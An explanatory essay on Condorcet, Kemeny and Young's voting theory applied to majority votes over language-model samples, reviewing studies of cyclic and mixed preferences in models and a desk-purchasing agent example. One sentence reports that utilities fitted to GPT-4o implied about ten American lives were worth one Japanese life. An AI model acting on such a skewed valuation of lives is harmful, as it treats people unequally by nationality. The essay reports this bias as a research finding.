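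When both premises are valuations, the votes can contradict each other even if all the samples agree about the facts. Suppose the agent should delete an old draft only if the space is worth more than the draft and acting at once is better than interrupting the user to ask. Suppose also that these questions are about what matters more, not what this particular user wants. If 60 per cent of samples accept each valuation, independently of the other, only 36 per cent accept both. With 101 samples voting on each question, the majority accepts both valuations but rejects deletion about 96 per cent of the time. With 1,001 samples, this almost always happens. The figures are the same for a court with a competence of 0.6 and two true premises. More competent judges would remove the court's contradiction, but the samples here have made no mistake that greater competence could correct.

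## Ranking three options by majority vote

A majority cycle among three options can likewise come from mistakes about a true order or from differences in values. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) calls the approach to voting that fits the first case "rationalist" and the one that fits the second "relativist". Rationalists look for the ranking most likely to be correct, and relativists look for a fair compromise.

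### Condorcet's sixty voters

Condorcet worked through a cycle among sixty voters. Young turns his three options into policies for reducing crime: hiring more police, lengthening prison sentences and training former convicts. The voters are trying to judge which policy reduces crime most per dollar, so there is a correct ranking, and they disagree about what it is:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
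|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | police | prison | training |
| 17 | prison | training | police |
| 2 | prison | police | training |
| 10 | training | police | prison |
| 8 | training | prison | police |

Police beats prison by 33 votes to 27, prison beats training by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. No ranking of the three options fits all three results, so at least one majority must be wrong.

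To decide which one to overrule, we can count how many pairwise votes agree with each possible ranking. Each voter compares three pairs, so there are 180 pairwise votes. The ranking "police, prison, training" agrees with 33 votes on the first pair, 42 on the second and 25 on the third, or 100 in all. The totals for the six rankings are:

| Ranking | Pairwise votes that agree |
|---|---|
| prison, training, police | 104 |
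| police, prison, training | 100 |
| prison, police, training | 94 |
| training, police, prison | 86 |
| training, prison, police | 80 |
| police, training, prison | 76 |

The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking with the highest total. Here it picks "prison, training, police", which overrules only the narrowest of the three majorities. Police comes last even though it has the most first-choice votes. More voters submitted "police, prison, training" (23) than the winning ranking (17).

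With three options, the Kemeny rule always breaks a cycle at its narrowest majority. Cases with four or more options are harder, and Condorcet's instructions for them were unclear. The Victorian mathematician Isaac Todhunter complained that their "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel". One natural reading is to reverse the narrowest majorities one by one until no cycle remains. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026) shows that this can miss the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In its example with 25 voters and four options, the method gives a ranking that agrees with 89 pairwise votes. Another ranking agrees with 90, because one of the reversals was unnecessary.

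No known method always finds the Kemeny ranking quickly when there are many options. But six options have only 720 possible rankings, which a computer can check instantly. Procaccia and colleagues note that standard software can often solve much larger problems.

### Why the ranking with most agreement is the most likely

Young showed that the Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true order, meaning the order that makes the observed votes most probable. He assumed that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and that judgments are independent across voters and pairs.

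Take any candidate ranking *R*, and let *s*(*R*) be the number of pairwise votes that agree with it. If *R* is the true order, those votes are correct and the other 180 − *s*(*R*) are wrong. The probability of the observed votes is then

$$p^{\,s(R)}(1-p)^{180-s(R)}=(1-p)^{180}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{s(R)}$$

The factor $(1-p)^{180}$ is the same for every ranking, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so the probability is highest for the ranking with the largest *s*(*R*). We don't need to know *p* to find that ranking. With *n* voters and *m* options, the same argument works with *nm*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise votes in place of 180.

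We do need *p* to know how much to trust the result. At *p* = 0.6, the votes are about five times ($1.5^4$) as probable under "prison, training, police" as under "police, prison, training". If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, the Kemeny ranking has an 82 per cent chance of being correct. At *p* = 0.51 it is still the best guess, but with only a 27 per cent chance.

The Kemeny rule can also serve as a compromise when there is no true order. Kemeny measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The ranking with the most pairwise agreement has the least total distance from the voters' rankings, which in this example is 180 − 104 = 76. Young describes this ranking as the median of the voters' opinions and compares it with the mean, which minimises the sum of the squared distances.

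The median and mean rankings can differ. Suppose that, of 41 voters, 21 rank three options A, B, C; 5 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 11 rank them C, B, A. The median is A, B, C, the ranking that an absolute majority submitted. The mean is B, A, C, because squaring the distances gives extra weight to the 11 voters furthest from the majority. Young finds the median more sensible. Someone who thinks a compromise should avoid leaving anyone very unhappy might choose the mean, and no fact about the options would prove them wrong.

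### Votes about C as evidence about A and B

Arrow's theorem applies even when there is a true order. The Kemeny rule violates one of the theorem's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and meets the others given some way to break ties. If nobody had voted on training, the group would have put police above prison by 33 votes to 27, but it puts prison above police once the votes on training are counted.

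When there is a true order, this is a reason to drop the condition. Suppose again that *p* is 0.6. The sixty votes on police against prison alone make it 92 per cent probable that police is the better policy, but all 180 votes make it 84 per cent probable that prison is better. Most voters think that prison is better than training, and most think that training is better than police. If both majorities are right, prison must be better than police. These two majorities outweigh the majority for police over prison because they are wider.

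In the party example, Ben's opinion of the hall is no evidence that the beach is better than the garden. At most, it suggests how strongly he feels about those two places. Young also gives two practical reasons for wanting independence. Without it, people can manipulate a result by adding options, and a group can't compare the options it has without considering all the others it might have had.

Condorcet made an early form of the independence argument against Borda's rule. In his example, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Borda's rule puts Paul first because of his bigger win over Jack. Condorcet objected that the rule uses votes about Jack to compare Peter with Paul, and that a method relying on such "irrelevant factors" is bound to lead to error.

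His own assumptions only partly support the objection. With *p* = 0.6, there is indeed a 60 per cent chance that Peter is better than Paul. But if *p* is below about 0.515, Paul is more likely to be better. When voters are often wrong, Jack may really belong between the other two, and the votes fit "Paul, Jack, Peter" much better than "Peter, Jack, Paul". Young had already pointed out in his 1988 paper that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option, although the Kemeny rule finds the most likely complete ranking.

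The Kemeny rule keeps a weaker form of independence, which Young calls local. If some options stand next to one another in the final ranking, their order stays the same when we ignore all the others. Adding or removing options that finish at the bottom therefore can't change the order at the top. By contrast, Young gives an example in which adding three weaker options reverses Borda's order of the top three. In the crime example, the Kemeny rule keeps prison above training if we ignore police, and training above police if we ignore prison. Police and prison can swap places if we ignore training, because it stands between them.

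Darlington's simulations (*In Elections, Irrelevant Alternatives Provide Relevant Data*, 2017) also suggest that votes involving a candidate who later drops out often help to identify the best of those who remain. He counted the most centrist candidate as the best, so his voting rules were estimating a fact about the electorate itself. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute. Stegenga used arguments from social choice theory to defend independence as a condition on combining evidence, and Lehtinen disputes that those arguments apply there.

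### Doubts about the error model

Young's derivation relies on assumptions about how voters make mistakes, and these assumptions don't describe people well. A voter who judges three pairs independently can give answers that form a cycle. At *p* = 0.6, 24 per cent of voters would do this, and the chance that all sixty of Condorcet's voters would submit consistent rankings would be less than one in ten million.

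Procaccia and colleagues describe a fix, the Mallows model, in which every voter has a consistent ranking. The probability that a voter holds a particular ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs on which it differs from the true order and $\phi$ is less than 1. This is equivalent to making voters start again whenever their pairwise judgments form a cycle, with $\phi = (1 - p)/p$. Multiplying the probabilities for all voters gives a value proportional to $\phi$ raised to the total number of disagreements, so the most likely order is again the one with the fewest disagreements, the Kemeny ranking.

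*Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato 2011) raises broader objections to this way of justifying a voting rule. Voters talk to one another and share sources of information, so their errors are not independent. They may also vote strategically instead of reporting what they believe. Finally, the most likely answer can depend on the details of the error model, and we may not know enough about voters' errors to specify one.

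He also objects that researchers often start with a familiar rule and then contrive a pattern of errors that would make it optimal, when they should describe the voters' errors first and derive the rule from them. Such patterns are easy to find for many rules. For example, Borda's rule picks the option most likely to be best if voters tend to recognise the best option in any pair that contains it but choose at random between the others. On that assumption, Paul, not Peter, is most likely to be the best candidate. If voters' errors can be correlated in any way, a suitable pattern exists for every voting rule, so the existence of one is no reason to prefer a rule.

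*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) later partly addressed the problem of shared information by showing that a suitable rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. A large society might meet this condition, but samples from one model that share a systematic mistake don't.

Some of the assumptions are easier to defend for language models than for people. If a program puts each pair in a separate prompt and draws new samples for it, the random variation on one pair doesn't affect the next. Strategic voting is also less of a worry when the model doesn't know there is a vote. The hardest assumption to defend is that the model is right more often than wrong on every pair.

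### One order or several

Suppose a program asks a model to compare A and B, B and C, and A and C in separate prompts, and takes a majority vote on each pair. In each pair, two thirds of the samples favour one option. A larger vote makes the three results more likely to form a consistent ranking, unless the majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In the first case, there is a true order, A, B, C, and each sample is right about each pair with probability 2/3. Let *P* be the probability that the vote on a pair returns the more common answer. With one sample per pair, *P* is simply 2/3. Two combinations of results form a cycle. Either the votes are right that A beats B and B beats C but wrong about A and C, or they are wrong about the first two pairs and right about A and C. The chance of a cycle is therefore

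$$P^2(1-P)+(1-P)^2P=P(1-P)$$

With one vote per pair, the chance of a cycle is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. With 25 votes per pair, the binomial formula gives *P* = 0.958, and the chance falls to 0.04.

In the second case, the model's samples are a mixture of orderings, which means that each sample follows one of several consistent rankings, drawn at random. Here a third of samples follow A, B, C; a third follow B, C, A; and a third follow C, A, B, the same pattern as the three friends' rankings of the venues. The more common answer on each pair again has probability 2/3, but now the three common answers form a cycle. The results are circular if all three votes return the common answer or if all three return the rare one:

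$$P^3+(1-P)^3=1-3P(1-P)$$

With one vote per pair, this is 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. No sample has circular preferences, but different samples answer the three questions. With 25 votes per pair, the chance of a cycle rises to 0.88. The figures for different numbers of votes are:

| Votes per pair | Vote returns the common answer | Cycle with one true order | Cycle with the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
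| 1 | 66.7% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 16.6% | 50.3% |
| 11 | 87.8% | 10.7% | 67.8% |
| 25 | 95.8% | 4.0% | 88.1% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes each choice more repeatable by the same amount in both cases. Two runs of the same comparison agree 56 per cent of the time with one vote per run and 92 per cent of the time with 25. With 25 votes, all three pairs return their more common answers 88 per cent of the time. Those answers form the true order in the first case and the cycle in the second.

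The program could force a consistent result by applying the Kemeny rule to the votes. In the first case, this removes the few remaining cycles. In the second, the three rankings in the mixture have equal support apart from chance, so the narrowest majority varies between runs and the program would in effect pick one of the three rankings at random. With 25 votes per pair, two runs would return the same ranking only about a third of the time, and drawing more votes would not improve this.

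A cycle can grow stronger with more votes even when a true order exists. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. The model is right two thirds of the time when it compares A with B or B with C, but a systematic error makes it choose C over A two thirds of the time. The pairwise votes then have the same probabilities as in the equal mixture, so no number of separate votes can distinguish the two cases.

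Asking each sample for a complete ranking might help distinguish the equal mixture from a mistaken model, because the mixture would produce only three of the six possible rankings, while a mistaken model might produce others. If the question is factual, checking the answers against the facts is a more direct test.

### One ordering, right or wrong

A fall in the number of cycles shows that the samples lean towards one ordering, but not that the ordering is correct, because the formula for a single true order, *P*(1 − *P*), gives the same value when *P* and 1 − *P* are swapped. Suppose the true order is A, B, C but the model tends towards C, B, A, so that it is right about each pair only a third of the time. Going from one vote to 25 still reduces the chance of a cycle from 2/9 to 0.04, exactly as it does for a model that is right two-thirds of the time. But this model's chance of getting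 the whole order right falls from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 14,000, while the better model's rises from 30 to 88 per cent.

The ordering can be based on something irrelevant. If every sample ranked party venues alphabetically, the model's choices would be perfectly coherent regardless of what Ana, Ben and Chloe wanted.

A large vote can be coherent even when the samples don't all agree. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of samples that follow the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, respectively. Then A beats B in a share 1 − *y* of the samples, B beats C in 1 − *z*, and C beats A in 1 − *x*. A large vote settles into a cycle only if all three of these shares are above one half, which requires *x*, *y* and *z* each to be below one half. If 60 per cent of samples follow A, B, C and the other two rankings have 20 per cent each, the chance of a cycle falls from 28 per cent with one vote per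 pair to about 15 per cent with 25 and 2 per cent with 101. A large vote then reliably returns A, B, C because most samples follow that ranking.

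## Models comparing cities, isotopes, jokes and lives

Whether large votes on a real model's choices form a ranking or a cycle depends on which orderings its samples follow. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young looked for those orderings in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in each of four sets:

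| Set | Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | Which US city has the greater population? | Census figures |
| Half-lives | Which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life? | Physical measurements |
| Jokes | Which joke is funnier? | Nothing outside people's tastes |
| Moral Machine | Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice? | Disputed |

Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and under four wordings, because a model may favour whichever option comes first or react to a phrase in the prompt. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. Each option was labelled with a random letter, and the model had to reply with one of the two.

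### A test for one noisy ordering

Researchers usually attribute a model's circular choices to random noise around a single ranking. In the simplest version, every item has a fixed score. For each comparison, the model adds random noise to both scores, drawn from the same distribution for every item, and picks the item with the higher total. The probability $p_{AB}$ that it picks A over B then depends only on A's score minus B's, and rises with that difference.

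If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. So whenever $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half,

$$p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires only that $p_{AC}$ be at least one half. Suppose a model picks A over B in 60 per cent of samples, B over C in 92 per cent, and A over C in 77 per cent. It violates the strong condition because 77 is less than 92, but it satisfies the weak one. A majority vote over many samples of each pair would still rank the options A, B, C. A majority cycle appears only when the weak condition fails too.

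Chawla and colleagues ranked the 50 items by their average win rate and took every set of three. For each set, they calculated how far $p_{AC}$ fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities (a shortfall of 0.15 in the example), then averaged these shortfalls. Some shortfall arises by chance in any finite sample. To estimate how much, they fitted a rising curve that gives the probability of winning from the gap between two items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of results from the curve and compared their shortfalls with the observed ones.

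The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and set, and remained larger when the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a full cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

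The size of the excess varied widely. Within a fixed wording and order, it was typically 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Both results are statistically significant, but the second is too small to matter to anyone asking the model about cities.

### Fitting several orderings

If one ordering can't explain the choices, perhaps several can. The researchers' model is a mixture of orderings with some added noise. For each comparison, it first draws one of up to five components, where component *k* has probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ the choice is then a coin flip. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into a probability of winning. The overall probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

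$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item *i* in component *k*.

Some components matter more than others, so the paper reports an effective number of components, the exponential of the entropy of the weights $\pi_k$. Two equally common components count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. The results were as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge properly:

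| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

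The highest counts are the least certain. The researchers allowed at most five components, and in tests on artificial data their method recovered five components less well than smaller numbers.

Averaged over the seven models in the table, the number of components is about the same for the two value-laden sets (2.4) as for the two factual ones (2.3), though one might expect a single ordering for facts and several for values. Gemma 4 31B has one component on moral dilemmas and about three on jokes, while OLMo 3 7B has nearly five on city populations, even though these have a true order.

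On the factual sets, extra components reflect mistakes. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it forty-first in its most common component and third in two others, which have a combined weight of 41 per cent.

A component count of 1.00 could mean either that a model knows the answers or that it knows nothing about them. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering of the cities follows their true populations closely. On half-lives, though, Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge hold several mistaken orderings, while models with no knowledge use one uninformative ranking.

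On the moral dilemmas, the researchers fitted the same mixture to crowdsourced human judgments and found an effective count of 2.57. The largest component, at 59 per cent, ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. Another, at 26 per cent, ranks saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, two models from the same family, have a correlation of only 0.06.

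Gemma 4's consistency on the dilemmas may well come from training that favoured one moral outlook. The second human component suggests that a sizeable minority of people would reject that outlook.

### Do the extra orderings predict anything?

A model with five sets of scores will nearly always fit past data better than a model with one. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The gains on cities and jokes were small or absent, which the paper attributes to those sets having close to one component. But by the paper's own counts, five of the seven models have clearly more than one component on jokes, and four have more than one on cities.

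Predictions can improve even when the components rank items the same way. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes how quickly the win rate rises as the gap in scores grows. Two components with the same ranking, one with widely spaced scores and one with narrow gaps, would together produce a differently shaped curve, which alone could improve the predictions. The Denver example shows that some components do rank items differently, but the gain in prediction doesn't measure how much their rankings differ.

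Something other than multiple orderings must cause many of the failures. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives has exactly one component, but its excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points is among the largest in the study. Across the 27 combinations for which the paper gives both figures, the correlation between the excess and the number of components is only about 0.3.

One candidate is noise that differs between items. Suppose joke A is divisive, with an average appeal of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, while jokes B and C have averages of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 1. If each joke's appeal varies independently and is normally distributed, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 92 per cent of the time and A beats C 77 per cent of the time. These figures, which violated the strong condition above, come from a single scale with a single order of averages. A violation therefore rules out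 a single ordering only if every item has the same kind of noise.

The letter labels could also bias the results. According to the paper, the program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them attached to the same items when it swaps the order. If a model tends to pick the letter K, the item labelled K gains an advantage in every sample of that pair, whatever the wording or order. The researchers did not test for this separately, but it is plausible because models in an earlier control agreed on letters after reading random strings. Label effects probably don't explain the better predictions, though, because the random letters on one pair carry no information about another pair.

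The test also uses the difference between two average win rates to approximate the difference between two scores. With enough samples, even a small approximation error could produce a statistically significant result, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across items, and that no evidence beyond the choices themselves yet confirms the components. They call a model a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that its choices look as if several orderings produced them. Their main practical point holds despite these doubts. A user normally receives one sample, so a ranking based on thousands of pooled samples may not describe the answer that user gets.

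### Circular choices by one person

A cycle in pooled samples could also arise because individual samples have circular preferences, as people sometimes do. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports a study in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

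Each partner in this circle beats the next on two of the three qualities. A student who always chose the partner who was better on more qualities would therefore have circular preferences without making a mistake or changing their mind. The student is in effect taking a majority vote among intelligence, looks and wealth. A language model that weighs an answer's accuracy against its style and length could do the same within a single sample.

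Researchers still disagree about whether people's preferences are truly circular, because transitive preferences that vary from one occasion to the next can produce the same pattern. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery is more likely than the next to pay the higher prize of the two, and the last is more likely than the first to do so. For some sets, a cycle was the most common pattern of preferences, even after they considered explanations in which preferences are transitive but vary at random.

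A study that puts each pair in a separate prompt can't distinguish samples with circular preferences from a mixture of samples with consistent ones. The model could instead compare all three pairs within one sample. If each sample were transitive but the majorities still formed a cycle, circular choices within samples could not be the cause.

### Evidence that preferences become more coherent

Other researchers have found much more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from 500 possibilities such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent. More capable models also had more decisive preferences, and a utility function predicted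 their choices more accurately.

This doesn't contradict the Vermont results. The 500 outcomes are far more varied than 50 jokes, the models included larger ones, and a cycle is a much more serious violation than a failure of strong stochastic transitivity. The utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also gives each outcome its own amount of noise, like the divisive joke above, so it can fit choices that the Vermont test would reject.

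But a low cycle rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because most sets of three outcomes from a varied list are easy to rank. For example, a model might sort the 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100, always prefer an outcome from a higher tier, and choose at random between outcomes in the same tier. A cycle could then occur only if all three outcomes were in the same tier, which happens in about 4 per cent of cases. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of those cases, so the overall cycle rate would be just under 1 per cent. A utility function that captured the tiers would predict about 90 per cent of the choices, even though a fifth of them were random.

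The cycle rate would thus detect a model with no overall ordering, but could easily miss a lack of preference between similar options. An agent mostly needs its preferences for those comparisons, since it rules out the obviously bad options early.

A model whose preferences rarely form cycles can still rank outcomes objectionably. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

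### Choices the model has to act on

In most of these experiments, nothing happens after the model states its preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, however, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever option they chose. In one experiment, the options were 200 Quora-style questions, and the model had to answer the one it picked. In another, the options were professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and the model had to begin the one it picked.

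On the questions, more capable models made fewer circular choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Part of this came from position bias, which was severe in some models. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option over the second by odds of about 257 to 1, other things being equal. When the program randomises the order, a model that always picks the first option effectively chooses at random between the two, so about a quarter of its sets of three will be cycles.

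Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias. On the questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). On the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 across 13 models (*p* = 0.42). They prefer the unfiltered results, since circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That reasoning is fair for describing behaviour, but if much of the improvement comes from a weaker habit of picking the first option, the unfiltered results are poor evidence that more capable models have better-ordered preferences among the tasks themselves.

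The models apparently answered each pair only once, so these cycle rates also include random variation. In *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2011) studied a chooser who draws a new random value for each option in every comparison and picks the option with the higher value. They proved that this chooser can produce cycles up to 8/27 of the time, or about 30 per cent. Only repeated samples of each pair can therefore show whether a cycle would persist in a larger vote.

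### Small effects of presentation

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, a trade-off with no correct answer. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk. This was a fairly easy test of transitivity, because any fixed trade-off between two numbers gives a consistent ranking.

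The models did less well when the presentation changed. Moving an investment to another position on the list could change how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a third investment that was worse in every respect could change the strength of preference between the first two. This violates a condition on a single chooser's choice probabilities called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from Arrow's condition of the same name on a group's ranking. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so the effect was visible only when the model was close to indifferent.

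Voting makes such effects larger. Suppose a model chooses investment A in 55 per cent of samples when A comes first and in 45 per cent when it comes second. With one sample, the order changes the chance of choosing A by 10 points. With a vote of 101 samples, A wins about 84 per cent of the time when it comes first and 16 per cent when it comes second, a difference of about 68 points. Using both orders equally often would remove this particular bias and leave the vote close to a tie, which better reflects the model's indifference.

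### Consistent choices that don't motivate

Even a stable ordering may have little effect outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues found some effect when they asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ordering carries over to another form of choice, but not that a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly.

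Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested that second possibility in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in four categories: saving followers of different religions, saving people in different countries, saving members of different animal species, and political policies. They fitted a utility function for each model and category, 28 in all. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

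The same models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. They were told in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which of the two pieces was better without seeing the promise of funding.

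| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from an even split, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The other comparisons show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the promises about funding had some effect.

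A small effect remains possible, and the test may have hidden a larger one. In three of the categories even the low-ranked outcome saves lives, so both versions of the prompt offered something good. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Still, the result shows why high predictive accuracy on forced choices isn't enough to establish that a model has a goal. The 94.4 per cent figure measures how predictably a model answers one kind of question, and it would be just as high for a model that had learned a consistent way of answering such questions but never used it for anything else.

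### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to measure both accuracy and cycle rates on the same samples, before and after a vote. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence on voting.

The closest work, *Voting with the Graph* (2025), improves the training of one model on another model's judgments by filtering out comparisons that form cycles. Its guarantees hold only if there is a true ranking, the judgments are right more than half the time, and cycles come mainly from random errors. The paper acknowledges that these conditions can fail, for example when one response is more accurate and another more creative. Filtering can then remove real disagreement along with random errors.

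*Generative AI voting* (2024) reports "transitivity" of 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 97.1 per cent for people. But this measures whether voters make the same choices on different kinds of ballot, such as picking one project or approving several. A voter could score 100 per cent and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or have a consistent ranking and score less.

The Vermont design could supply the missing figures. For each pair of cities, a program could draw 1, 5 and 25 of the existing samples, take the majority answer, and count the correct answers and the cycles. It could count cycles in the same way for the moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. For GPT-OSS 20B, the cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman should appear more often as each vote includes more samples, because a majority of the model's samples supports each step of the cycle.

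## An agent making purchases for a user

A user asks an agent to buy a wooden desk for a spare room. The user can spend at most £250 and needs the desk before starting a new job on 14 June. For each decision, the agent draws several samples and follows the majority.

Some of the agent's decisions concern plain facts, such as the price on the seller's page, whether the desk will arrive by a certain date, and whether the user's message mentions a budget. If samples disagree about any of these, at least one is mistaken, so the vote is epistemic aggregation. Voting may still be a poor method, since rereading the price takes less work than drawing 25 samples and is more reliable.

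Other decisions depend on what the user would want. Suppose the agent finds a wide desk and a narrow one at the same price. The user has never mentioned width but would choose the wide desk if shown both. That preference is a fact about the user, and the samples are estimates of it. The program has to specify which fact to estimate, because the desk the user would choose today may not be the one they would be happier with in a year.

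Extra votes add little here, because every sample is based on the same few lines about the user. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who might send this message would choose the wide desk, and nothing in the message shows which people they are. A well-informed model will tend to choose the wide desk, and a vote of 101 samples may choose it almost every time. That choice will still be wrong for 40 per cent of these users. Asking the user which desk they prefer would remove that error.

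Some trade-offs remain unsettled even then. Suppose one desk is sturdy and costs £240, while another is lighter and costs £170. The user has never weighed sturdiness against £70, and would pick the cheaper desk if shown prices first but the sturdier one if shown photographs first. Because the user has no settled preference for the samples to estimate, a larger vote would only reveal the model's own leaning, which may be a mixture of several orderings.

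### What would show one side to be wrong

To help separate these cases, the agent's designer can ask what finding would lead both sides of a split vote to agree that one of them was mistaken. A finding is something people could learn by observing, calculating or asking, such as a test result, a delivery record or the user's reply, even if it isn't available yet. Samples can't confer, so the designer has to imagine two sensible, well-informed people casting the opposing votes.

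Here is the test applied to five decisions:

| Decision | What would settle a split vote | What the vote combines |
|---|---|---|
| Which code fix stops the agent's program from ordering twice | Running both fixes in a simulated shop | Estimates |
| How likely the desk is to arrive before 14 June | A long record of similar deliveries | Estimates |
| Whether this user would choose the wide desk | The user's own answer, if it is steady | Estimates |
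| Whether to process a bank statement quickly online or slowly in private | The facts and the user's wishes, if they go far enough | Estimates, and perhaps valuations |
| How two housemates should divide a furniture budget | Perhaps nothing, once their needs and wishes are known | Valuations |

The code fix is the easiest to check, although both fixes may work. If both do, any remaining disagreement might be about which is easier to maintain or how much the user cares about tidy code. Later experience could settle the question of maintenance.

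If one sample puts the chance of on-time delivery at 70 per cent and another at 60, a single desk arriving on 12 June proves neither wrong. But forecasters can score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting an on-time delivery as 1 and a late one as 0, with lower scores being better. If such desks arrive on time 70 per cent of the time, forecasts of 0.7 score 0.21 on average and forecasts of 0.6 score 0.22. With a long enough record, both forecasters should accept that 0.7 is the better forecast.

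Suppose the seller offers credit and wants figures from the user's bank statement. An online service can extract the figures in ten seconds but keeps a copy of the statement for thirty days. A program on the user's own computer takes twenty minutes. Some samples may favour the online service only because they assume that it deletes files at once, and checking its terms would correct that mistake. The user may also have said never to upload financial documents, which would settle the choice. But if the samples agree about the delay, the copy and the risk of a leak, and the user has no view, they can differ only about how much privacy is worth compared with speed.

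The housemates have £500 between them. One wants a £350 desk and the other wants a £250 desk. Even if the agent knew everything about both people, it would still have to decide which of them doesn't get the desk they want. They might accept a rule such as equal shares, but that wouldn't show that either of them was mistaken about what they wanted.

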